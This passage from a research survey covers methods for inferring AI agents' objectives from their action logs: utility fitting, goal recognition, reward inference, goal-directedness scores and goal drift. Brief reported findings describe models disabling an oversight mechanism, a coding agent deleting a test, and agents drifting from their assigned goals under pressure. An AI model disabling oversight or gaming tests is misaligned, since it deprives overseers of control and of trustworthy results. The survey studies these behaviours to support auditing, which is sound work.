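| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became vaguer. The gap also shrank on states the probes had not seen in training, from 0.316 to 0.199.

The two columns use different value functions, each fitted to its own set of actions, so part of the fall in the gap may come from a better fit after reasoning rather than more consistent behaviour. The value of information also depends on how well the probe works. The model had the full map in its prompt throughout, so a vague probe reading may only mean that the last few words of its reasoning carry less information about position. In one check on 15 states, the model was right every time when asked directly which neighbouring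 squares were blocked, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

When asked directly, the model correctly reported in three cases that a wall blocked a direction, then chose that direction anyway. A simple mistake is a much more natural explanation for these moves than a preference for the current square. But because a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, they would count as such a preference under the value model.

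To test whether the features caused the low accuracy, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the moves of a perfect route planner. In a separate maze with four rooms, the value model predicted 96.0% of the planner's moves but only 45.4% of the language model's. The activations evidently contain enough information to work out the best move. However, 96% is not a fair target for the language model, because the planner follows a fixed rule, whereas the language model's reasoning involves random sampling and can end differently on a second visit to the same state. If its most common move in each state accounts for 60% of its choices there, even perfect values will predict only 60% of them.

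The wording of the reasoning strongly affected the moves. The researchers cut the reasoning short and added a sentence asserting that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was 95% or more. Changing the activations worked far less well. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size.

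An observer whose log omits the reasoning could therefore mistake the effect of one sentence for a preference between squares. The activation experiments also did not alter the fitted values, so they do not show whether those values correspond to an internal goal.

### Separating preferences from patience and habit

Delayed consequences and mixed motives were largely absent from the maze, where the agent had a single goal that the researchers knew. They are central to the games in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). The language models Gemma 4 31B (Google), Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) and Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) each played games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's rule. In every round, both players received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to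 10.

In the *public goods game*, the number is a contribution that gives the contributor back less than they put in but also pays the partner. In the *collective-risk dilemma*, players may lose some of the tokens they keep if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, they choose how much effort to put into harvesting a shared stock, which can collapse if they take too much. Choices in all three games also change an environmental score, which players can see but which never adds to their earnings.

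The public goods game shows why an action log can be misleading. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner. In a single round, the contributor loses 0.4 tokens, so contributing suggests some concern for the partner or the environment. But if there are more rounds and the partner copies the agent's previous contribution, a token contributed now also brings the agent 0.9 tokens in the next round, for a total gain of 0.5. A completely selfish agent should then contribute in every round except the last, provided it values next round's tokens at more than 0.4/0.9, or about 44%, of this round's. An agent that contributes may therefore be generous or just patient, and one that keeps its tokens may be selfish or may have failed to look ahead.

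Abels and colleagues describe the agent's preferences with a utility function, shown here without a constant factor:

U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_aY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env·E

X is the agent's own total, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The material weight θ_m covers both players' tokens, and θ_a is the partner's share of that weight. A positive θ_eq penalises inequality and a negative one rewards it. The absolute values of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env must add up to 1, because only the ratios between these weights can be inferred from choices. In the single-round example, an agent that ignores equality and the environment should contribute if 0.9θ_a is greater than 0.4(1 − θ_a), which is true when θ_a is above about 0.31.

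Five further parameters describe how the agent turns these preferences into choices. One is the precision with which it picks better options, the inverse of the softmax temperature. The others are its discount factor, its tendency to repeat its last choice, the probability ω that it considers only the current round, and the probability ε of a *lapse*, a choice made completely at random. Together they give

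P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full(a) + ωP_one(a)] + ε/11

P_full is the probability that the agent makes the choice if it considers all the remaining rounds, and P_one is the probability if it considers only the current round. If P_full is 0.8, P_one is 0.1, ω is 0.25 and ε is 0.11, the agent makes this choice about 57% of the time.

The method uses Bayesian inference to estimate the preferences and the decision parameters together. If generosity and patience explain the choices equally well, the result keeps both as possible explanations. To distinguish between them, the researchers varied the number of rounds, the payoffs and the partner's rule. They used 500 scenarios per game and ran 100 of them ten times and the rest once, for a total of 1,400 games for each model and set of instructions.

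### Recovering instructed priorities

The researchers also gave the agents 24 personas written in ordinary language. One described an agent that cared only about its own material outcome, and another described one that cared about equality and the environment. For 23 of the personas, the intended weights were clear enough to compare with the estimated weights. The correlation between the two was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game.

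These correlations combine all four weights and include many extreme personas, so they can be high even if the method confuses moderate ones. The averages for particular weights show where this happened:

| Intended weight | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Altruism (θ_a) of 0 | 0.05 |
| Altruism of 1 | 0.93 |
| Material weight (θ_m) of ⅓ | 0.47 |
| Material weight of ½ | 0.48 |
| Environmental weight (θ_env) of 1, public goods | 0.88 |
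| Environmental weight of 1, collective risk | 0.99 |
| Environmental weight of 1, common pool | 0.42 |

The method clearly distinguished selfish personas from generous ones, but on average it barely distinguished a material weight of one third from a weight of one half. The purely environmental persona also looked much less environmental in the common-pool game. There, a player who harvests less protects the stock and can also earn more, because returns fall as total effort rises. The choices may contain little evidence about which motive drove them, or the agents may have followed the persona less closely in that game.

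Abels and colleagues then tested predictions on scenarios left out of the fitting. Their full model generally did better than an ideal planner, whether the planner had the instructed priorities or fitted ones. The most informative comparison was with a model that had the instructed priorities but fitted values for precision, patience, repetition and the other parameters. The full model's lead over this model was smaller but statistically significant on every measure in every game. The agents' departures from their instructions were therefore regular enough to help predict new choices. These departures may reflect different priorities, or the fitted weights may be compensating for a motive that the utility function leaves out.

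The researchers also used the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal planner that had the instructed priorities. The transferred parameters usually predicted the exact choice at least as accurately as the planner did. They were more accurate in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma, but slightly less accurate for Qwen in the common-pool game and for Muse in the transfer from the common-pool game to public goods.

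The transferred parameters always gave the observed choices a higher probability than the planner did, but this is an easy test, because the planner gives almost no probability to anything except its preferred move. They also did better every time on a fairer measure, which accounts for how close a predicted contribution is to the actual one. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best, perhaps because that game combines a personal cost with the prevention of a shared loss. The results for payoffs and environmental effects were mixed, and every transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game predicted them less accurately than the planner did.

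### When questionnaires and games disagree

The same agents also took 15 tests adapted from or inspired by behavioural economics, with 220 menus in all. In a typical test, the agent divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these answers, so they could compare the two sets of weights directly.

Without a persona, the agents looked much less generous in the games than in the questionnaires. In the questionnaires, all three models gave about equal weight to their own tokens and the recipient's, and a high weight to the environment. In every game, their estimated altruism was close to zero and their environmental weight was substantially lower. The researchers then used the questionnaire weights to predict choices in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. All three models earned more for themselves than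 predicted in all three games, so poor planning can't fully explain the difference between the questionnaires and the games.

Abels and colleagues conclude that preferences measured in isolated tests do not consistently carry over to strategic situations. But what was at stake also differed between the two settings. In the questionnaires, environmental tokens went to a non-profit organisation or paid for the retirement of emission permits, whereas the games only changed an abstract score. The game prompts also told the agents that their partner followed a fixed rule, which may have suggested a computer program rather than a person. A model could consistently value benefits to people and charities and still ignore a scripted partner's tokens. The questionnaire weights would then fail to predict its choices in the games, even though its preferences had not changed.

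This would also help explain why estimates from different games generally agreed better with each other than with the questionnaires, particularly for the material and environmental weights. All three games used the same kind of partner and the same abstract score. The observer would also have to estimate what the agent expected the partner to do if the partner were unknown or adaptive. Abels and colleagues did not test this case.

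### Asking a language model to name the goal

An observer can give the log to a language model and ask what the agent was trying to do, instead of fitting a utility function. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, measured how well this works on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The language models were the observers, and the actions they read came from an established benchmark of planning problems, not from another language model.

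Each model received the rules of the puzzle, the starting position, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average), and some or all of the actions in order. It had to give the goals scores that added up to 1. Gusmão and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the true goal had the highest score or tied for it. Since a model could do well by giving many goals the same top score, they also calculated precision, which gives half credit if the true goal is one of two tied for the top score, a third if it is one of three, and so on.

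| Observer | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions | Precision with 10% | Precision with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |

The last row shows results for a conventional program that uses *landmarks*, actions that any plan for a given goal must include. A goal with four landmarks scores ¾ if three of them appear in the log. With a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS was correct more often than this program, but it named an average of 4.9 goals, compared with the program's 1.3. With the complete log, GPT-OSS almost matched the program's accuracy and had higher precision.

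GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed as it saw more of the log. Gusmão and colleagues infer that it relied on which goals seemed plausible in general and did not use the additional actions. Its explanations were also unreliable. In one case, it wrote that none of the possible goals mentioned a certain block, although several did. The models wrote their explanations after assigning the scores, so asking for the explanations first might produce better results.

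All these figures depend on a list of candidate goals that always included the true one. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would have to write that list. If the real objective were missing, the scores would still add up to 1, and a wrong goal would score highest. Each of the benchmark's agents also had a definite goal, whereas a language-model agent may be following several instructions at once.

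### Rewards that people can read

A language model can also write the reward function as a short program that people can inspect. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) give a language model examples of skilled and random behaviour and ask it to write Python functions that score the skilled examples higher. They then show the model the examples that a function scores incorrectly, ask for a revised version, keep the best functions and repeat. The method needs no description of the task.

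None of the demonstrators were language models. In BabyAI, a set of simple grid tasks, the demonstrations came from a scripted program that solves each task optimally. With eight skilled demonstrations per task, the inferred reward functions perfectly separated skilled from random behaviour on held-out examples. When one function covered many tasks, new agents trained on it succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. On one newly invented task, however, agents succeeded 35% of the time with the inferred function and 79% with the true reward. An inferred function can therefore distinguish finished tasks from random play and still be worse for training than the true reward.

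In a test on Android phones, the demonstrations came from people using the Clock app, and the negative examples came from other apps. A reward function could do well on such data by recognising the Clock app, without detecting whether the person had set the timer correctly. Sapora and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train agents on Clock tasks, a more demanding check.

When a reward program gave too little guidance for training, Sapora and colleagues asked the language model to add intermediate rewards, so that the score rose steadily along each skilled demonstration. These extra terms help a new agent learn, but an auditor reading the code could mistake them for the original agent's objectives.

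Sapora and colleagues also found that their method performs poorly when a situation is described by many numbers, as with a simulated humanoid robot. The method might work better on the logs of language-model agents, which are mostly text, but these logs can be very long.

### Logs from everyday software

Work on everyday computer logs often concerns the person using the software. *Act2Intention* (2026) divides a stream of phone actions into separate intentions, such as ordering a latte without ice through a delivery app. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) infers people's preferences from their web browsing, on the assumption that they act rationally. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) describes a user's goal from actions and screenshots, and notes that someone who picks a flight may have chosen it for its price or for its departure time. The same ambiguity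 arises when an agent books the flight. To resolve it, an observer would need to see what the agent chooses when the cheaper flight leaves at a worse time.

Reward inference from the logs of coding, browsing and computer-use agents appears to be rare. IRL is more often used to train language models, as in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns a reward from expert reasoning and then trains a model to increase it. Software logs also lack information that researchers had for the maze and the economic games. They knew the maze's 142 states and the result of every move, as well as the games' exact payoffs and the partner's rule. For the coding agent that deleted a test, an observer would have to decide which facts about the files count as the agent's situation, estimate how likely each command was to work, and recover everything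 the agent had in its context at the time.

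## Does a single objective describe an agent system at all?

A single objective describes some agent systems well, but a fitting procedure will return one for any system, because it reports the best of its candidates even if all of them describe the system badly. A poor fit is a particular risk with agents, because the model, the system prompt, the user and the scaffold all influence what the system does, and their influence can change during a run. In simulated share trading, for example, several models spent new money on one goal while keeping old investments that served another.

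### A system with no consistent ranking

Suppose a coding agent can deal with a bug by patching it (A), rewriting the module (B) or asking the user (C). Its scaffold has three components vote on every choice between two options.

| Component | Its ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Programmer | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Reviewer | C, A, B | A | C | C |
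| Majority | None | A | B | C |

Each component is consistent, but the system as a whole chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The ranking A, B, C matches two of these choices, and no ranking matches all three. Some ranking will always match at least two of the three choices, whatever the system chooses from each pair, so two is the lowest score the best ranking can get.

With only three options, even a perfect match would be weak evidence. If a system tossed a coin for each pair, some ranking would match all three choices 75% of the time. With five options this falls to 12%, and with ten it is about one in ten million.

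Fitted to the same votes, the Bradley–Terry rule gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts every choice at 50%, because any gap between the scores that improves one prediction worsens the others by more. A completely predictable system therefore looks indifferent. An observer who saw only the votes on A against B and B against C would find a ranking that fits them perfectly, then wrongly predict A over C.

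The scaffold can also determine the outcome even if it encodes no preference about bugs. If all three options are available, it might hold a vote between two of them and then put the winner against the third. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so an apparent preference may come entirely from the order of the votes.

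To test whether a fitted objective explains anything, an observer can hold back some comparisons and check whether the scores predict them better than a guess that ignores the options. The observer can also run the same procedure on choices made by coin toss. If it fits those about as well, the fitted objective explains nothing. Mazeika and colleagues found that large models rarely show cyclic preferences when they answer questions one at a time, but they tested single models, not systems of several components.

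### Scoring how much an objective explains

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how well a utility function predicts a system's behaviour. They take the softmax policies for that utility, with every possible degree of precision, and pick the one that best predicts the system's actions. The score is its advantage over random guessing. For a single decision with n options,

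MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(action) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. β is the precision, the inverse of the softmax temperature, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best softmax policy does too, and the average log-probability of the mouse's moves under that policy is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the measure treats avoiding something as just as goal-directed as seeking it. If the mouse's moves had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the score would be zero.

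If the utility is unknown, the score is the highest that any utility in a chosen class achieves, and the choice of class can make the result meaningless. When the utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because some utility rewards exactly what the system does. A bottle cap perfectly optimises a reward of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful, and they restrict the utility to other variables, such as the agent's position.

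This choice changes the voting system's score. If the utility depends only on the selected option, and the three pairs come up equally often, the system scores zero, the same as a coin flip. If the utility can also depend on which pair was on offer, the system scores 0.69, but the "utility" is then just a list of its choices. Still, the observer can't simply ban such dependence, because an agent that follows instructions should pursue different goals when given different instructions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore include the instruction among the variables for such agents.

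They tested the measure in a four-by-ten grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they replaced more of an optimal policy's moves with random ones, the score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for the true reward fell even though the policies were still optimal, because the goal became easier to reach by accident.

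However, a neural network that could represent many different utilities repeatedly found one with a high score. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the true reward did, even though the policy was optimal for the true reward.

The measure also has trouble separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. They add that computing the score requires running policies in the environment, so an action log alone is not enough.

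### Ability and effort

An agent may score badly because it lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this effect by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

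One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. Suppose a model's measuring ability should let it average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. The model's score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that could average 17.5 cm but also averaged 16.5 cm would score only 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

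To estimate the ability, the researchers separately asked each model to work out one block's height. They recorded its errors and simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of that size and then chose the best blocks. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build the towers despite random disturbances, or do all of this without knowing the heights.

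Most of the eight models, which were available in spring 2025, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its estimated ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model. They acknowledge that hundreds of tasks in many settings would be a better test.

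Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could then be competently pursuing two objectives, a tall tower and a short transcript. The score only measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a low score could reflect either a second objective or a lack of effort.

### Changing the maze but not the task

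If a goal explains behaviour, the explanation should still hold after changes unrelated to the goal. Arghal and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, the model that picked up useless keys in their mazes. Its average share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in seven-by-seven mazes to 78.7% in fifteen-by-fifteen ones. They also reflected, rotated or transposed the mazes, or swapped the start and goal positions. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually going right.

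The model could also pursue an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. But in a maze with two equally short routes, one containing a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical maze without the key. The objective "reach the goal" therefore explains most of the behaviour in these mazes, but not the model's consistent attraction to keys.

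### Whose objective does the log show?

An instruction can supply the objective that an observer later attributes to the model. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. Disabling oversight matters for safety, but a reward function fitted to that behaviour would largely reflect the prompt.

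Instructions can also conflict. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage shares for a fictional fund. They instructed the models to maximise profit in the system prompt, then to minimise emissions in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, usually followed the user. An observer who saw only the trades would infer opposite preferences, although both behaviours might come from a general rule about whose instructions to follow.

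In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the system prompt halfway through a run without announcing the change. The agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, and the new prompt asked for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit. The profit objective was no longer in the system prompt, but the agent's earlier actions were still in its context. Messages in the simulation also pushed the agent towards profit, so these actions may not be the only cause.

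The model may not have a single set of objectives either. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic compares a model trained only to predict text to an author who must work out what the characters in a story want. If the comparison also holds for a finished assistant, the objectives inferred from an action log would be those of the character the model is playing, and a different prompt could lead it to play another character.

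The practical way to find which part of a system an objective comes from is to rerun the same tasks, replacing one part at a time. If the fitted weights stay the same with a new model but change with a new system prompt, they come from the prompt. The instructed personas in the economic games had this kind of effect. When the parts interact, the objective may have no single source. The same conflicting instructions led GPT-5.1 to seek profit and Gemini to avoid emissions, so neither the instructions nor the model alone determined the result.

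### When the objective changes during a run

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues designed the trading simulation to measure it (*Technical Report*, 2025). The system prompt gives the agent a goal, and emails and news reports then push it towards the opposite one. The main drift score is the share of the budget that goes to suitable investments in a run without pressure, minus the share in a run with pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

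With a short statement of the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them to pursue only the stated goal reduced drift significantly. The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Drift was usually greater in what the agents failed to sell than in what they bought.

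Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the earlier part of the run. When they replaced it with one long message that repeated a single token, most drift scores were much lower, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their context. But an agent that copies random strings stops using its trading tools and gets the maximum drift score, so a high score doesn't always mean that a new objective has replaced the old one.

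Menon and colleagues repeated the work with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. When these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. An agent that works from another agent's log may therefore adopt that agent's apparent objective.

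The newer models showed the clearest mixture when they took over after a temporary 32-step phase devoted to low emissions. Most of them identified profit as the current goal and bought profitable shares, but didn't sell the low-emission shares they already held. A utility fitted to the purchases would favour profit, while one fitted to the whole portfolio would give considerable weight to emissions. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the entire portfolio within ten steps.

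Some apparent drift occurred because the model misunderstood its instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal perfectly until the system prompt stated that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held. Results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered well after taking over a run that had drifted.

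### Fitting more than one objective

A system can have conflicting values and still have a single objective. The polite-speech model that Murthy and colleagues fitted weighs honesty against kindness in a single utility function, which can't produce cyclic preferences or change halfway through a log.

An observer can describe a change of objective by fitting one objective to each part of the log and estimating where the switch happens. Suppose an agent makes ten low-emission investments and then ten profitable ones. If a single utility depends only on which of these two types an investment is, its best fit to the log is indifference, which gives each choice a probability of ½. The probability of the whole sequence is then about one in a million. A model with one switch predicts every choice correctly once the switch point and the order of the goals are specified. There are 19 possible switch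 points and two possible orders. If all 38 combinations are equally likely, the sequence has a probability of 1 in 38, which is about 28,000 times higher than under the single utility.

The advantage disappears if the model can switch objectives after every choice without penalty. There are then about a million possible patterns of switching, and the probability of the observed pattern is again about one in a million. A model with enough objectives can fit any log, so each additional objective has to improve predictions of choices the observer did not use to fit the model.

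If the objectives alternate, the observer can use a *mixture model*. The observer guesses which choices belong together, fits a utility to each group, reassigns each choice to the utility that explains it best, and repeats the last two steps. If the coding agent's votes were recorded, the observer could skip this and fit a ranking to each component directly. The majority decisions alone don't show how many components there are or what each one prefers.

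### What makes a goal the system's own?

*Interpretationism*, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system need not be conscious or very intelligent. *What does ChatGPT want?* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) applies this view to ChatGPT. The case for the view is that people already attribute goals to one another and to animals without inspecting their brains, and that these attributions predict behaviour. An interpretationist could say that the voting system has no preference among its three options, because no ranking explains its choices well.

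The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a good explanation. MEG provides a standard, but its result depends on the variables the analyst chooses. Two objectives can also explain a log equally well but predict different behaviour afterwards. An interpretationist can reply that behaviour includes what the system would do in untested situations. This may settle which goal the system has, but it doesn't help an observer who has only the log.

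Others look for goals in a system's internal structure. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), discusses learning a system's goals and plans from its internal processes. This approach could distinguish systems that behave alike for different reasons, such as a model whose goal is to be helpful and one that helps only to pass a test. MacDermott and colleagues accept that internal methods could also work better in new situations, but consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

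Arghal and colleagues provide some evidence for internal structure. They trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from gpt-oss-20b's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one, so some apparent failures may have been sensible moves based on a mistaken map. In the densest mazes the figure was 37.4%, which is weaker evidence because a random move would match a single best direction 25% of the time. Another probe predicted the model's next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

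As with Mazeika and colleagues' probes for utilities, reading this information from the activations doesn't establish that it causes the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to answer such questions on their own.

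Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow, and the observer chooses how finely to describe the goal. If two mice are competing for the cheese, one that moves away from it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, so the observer can't infer its goal without a theory of what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it.

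They also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that goals aren't directly encoded in weights, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the experiment only shows that these classifiers couldn't read the task from the weights. Running each network on a few examples would probably have revealed its task.

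Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about description is stronger, but it doesn't show that all descriptions are equally good. For example, replacing the cheese with a yellow sponge would distinguish between two of the mouse's possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching agents interact in realistic simulations.

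Summerfield and colleagues have a different complaint, which is that research on *scheming*, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, has weak standards of evidence. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers relied on impressive anecdotes and rarely considered simpler explanations. When the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out scheming, but they want researchers to state what would count as evidence for it and to include control conditions. Suitable controls for an agent's inferred objective would include a run without the instruction that supplies the goal and a run without the earlier actions that the agent might be copying.

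## Do inferred objectives predict behaviour they were not fitted to?

Inferred objectives usually predict a model's choices between new options of the same kind, and also predict its advice about those options. They have mostly failed to predict how well it does other tasks. In the most direct experiment, seven language models wrote no better when success would lead to an outcome they ranked highly than when it would lead to one they ranked low.

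### Four tests

Suppose an observer fits a utility model to the choices of a language model and finds that the language model prefers saving giant pandas to saving king cobras. The observer can test this finding in four ways, from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New items | Only the options | Does the model prefer pandas to giraffes, a pair left out of the fitting? |
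| New situations | The setting, but not the outcomes at stake | Which wildlife charity does it recommend to a user? |
| Different tasks | The work the model has to do | Does it write a better essay if the prize money will save pandas? |
| Deliberate changes | The system or its instructions | What does it choose after someone tells it to put reptiles first? |

The harder tests require more assumptions. To predict behaviour in a new situation, the observer also has to know what the model believes. Even then, the prediction may fail, because Bellot and colleagues proved that a known goal may not determine an agent's decisions once conditions change. For a prediction to carry over to a different task, the model also has to treat the outcome as a reason to work harder. To predict the effect of a deliberate change, the observer has to know which parts of the system the change will affect.

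A test on new items can still be too easy if the held-out items closely resemble the fitted ones. In their economic games, Abels and colleagues kept every round and repetition of a scenario together, so they never fitted their model to one run of a scenario and tested it on another. For the questionnaires, in one version of the test, they also removed from the fitting data any menu with the same payoffs as a held-out menu.

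### Predictions that need no objective

An inferred objective is useful for prediction only if it beats simpler methods, such as guessing that the agent will repeat its last action. If that guess is right 80% of the time, a utility function that is right 75% of the time is the worse predictor. Repetition can also distort the fit, so Abels and colleagues included it in their model as a number b added to the log-odds of the previous action. If b is 1, the odds of that action against any other are about 2.7 times what the utilities alone would imply.

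Another simple method is to ask the model. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' stated reasons with weights fitted to their choices. They tested four models, each with and without reasoning, on choices between two options such as drugs. Each drug had a low, medium or high level of efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each was better than the other in at least one respect. With the levels coded as −1, 0 and 1, the fitted rule was

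log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β × (A's level − B's level)

The sum runs over the four attributes, each with its own weight β, and β₀ captures any general bias towards option A. Suppose β₀ is 0, safety has a weight of 1.2 and efficacy 0.8. If drug A is two levels safer and one level less effective, and the drugs are otherwise equal, the log-odds are 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. The rule predicts that the model chooses A 83% of the time, because A's safety advantage outweighs its lower efficacy.

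The fitted weights correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices on new pairs. In 61% of cases, the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice was also the one the model named as most important. This figure understates the agreement, because when the prediction is wrong, that attribute favours the option the model did not choose. If the models always named an attribute that favoured their own choice, every match was in a correctly predicted case, and the match rate among those cases was about 76% (61.0/80.4). But at most three attributes can favour the chosen option, so a random guess among them would match at least a third of the time.

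The stated reasons therefore carry some information about the choices. But a reason given along with a choice doesn't predict that choice in advance, and the fitted weights are only a reconstruction of what drove it. The costs that medical models reported to Yamin and colleagues were a fairer test of asking models about their objectives, and those reported costs explained fewer decisions than the fitted costs did.

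### From preferences to advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to advice, refusals and unrelated tasks. They used five leading models and 72 entities that a user might donate to, but don't disclose the models or the type of entity.

They first asked each model which of two entities had the more positive impact on the world. They presented all 2,556 pairs five times, alternating the order, and scored each entity by how often it won. Separately, they asked each model to rank 36 of the entities. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 in every model, where 1 means an identical order. As a check, they also had the models sort the entities alphabetically. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order had almost no correlation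 with the preferences.

In new conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to support. The advice closely followed the inferred preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

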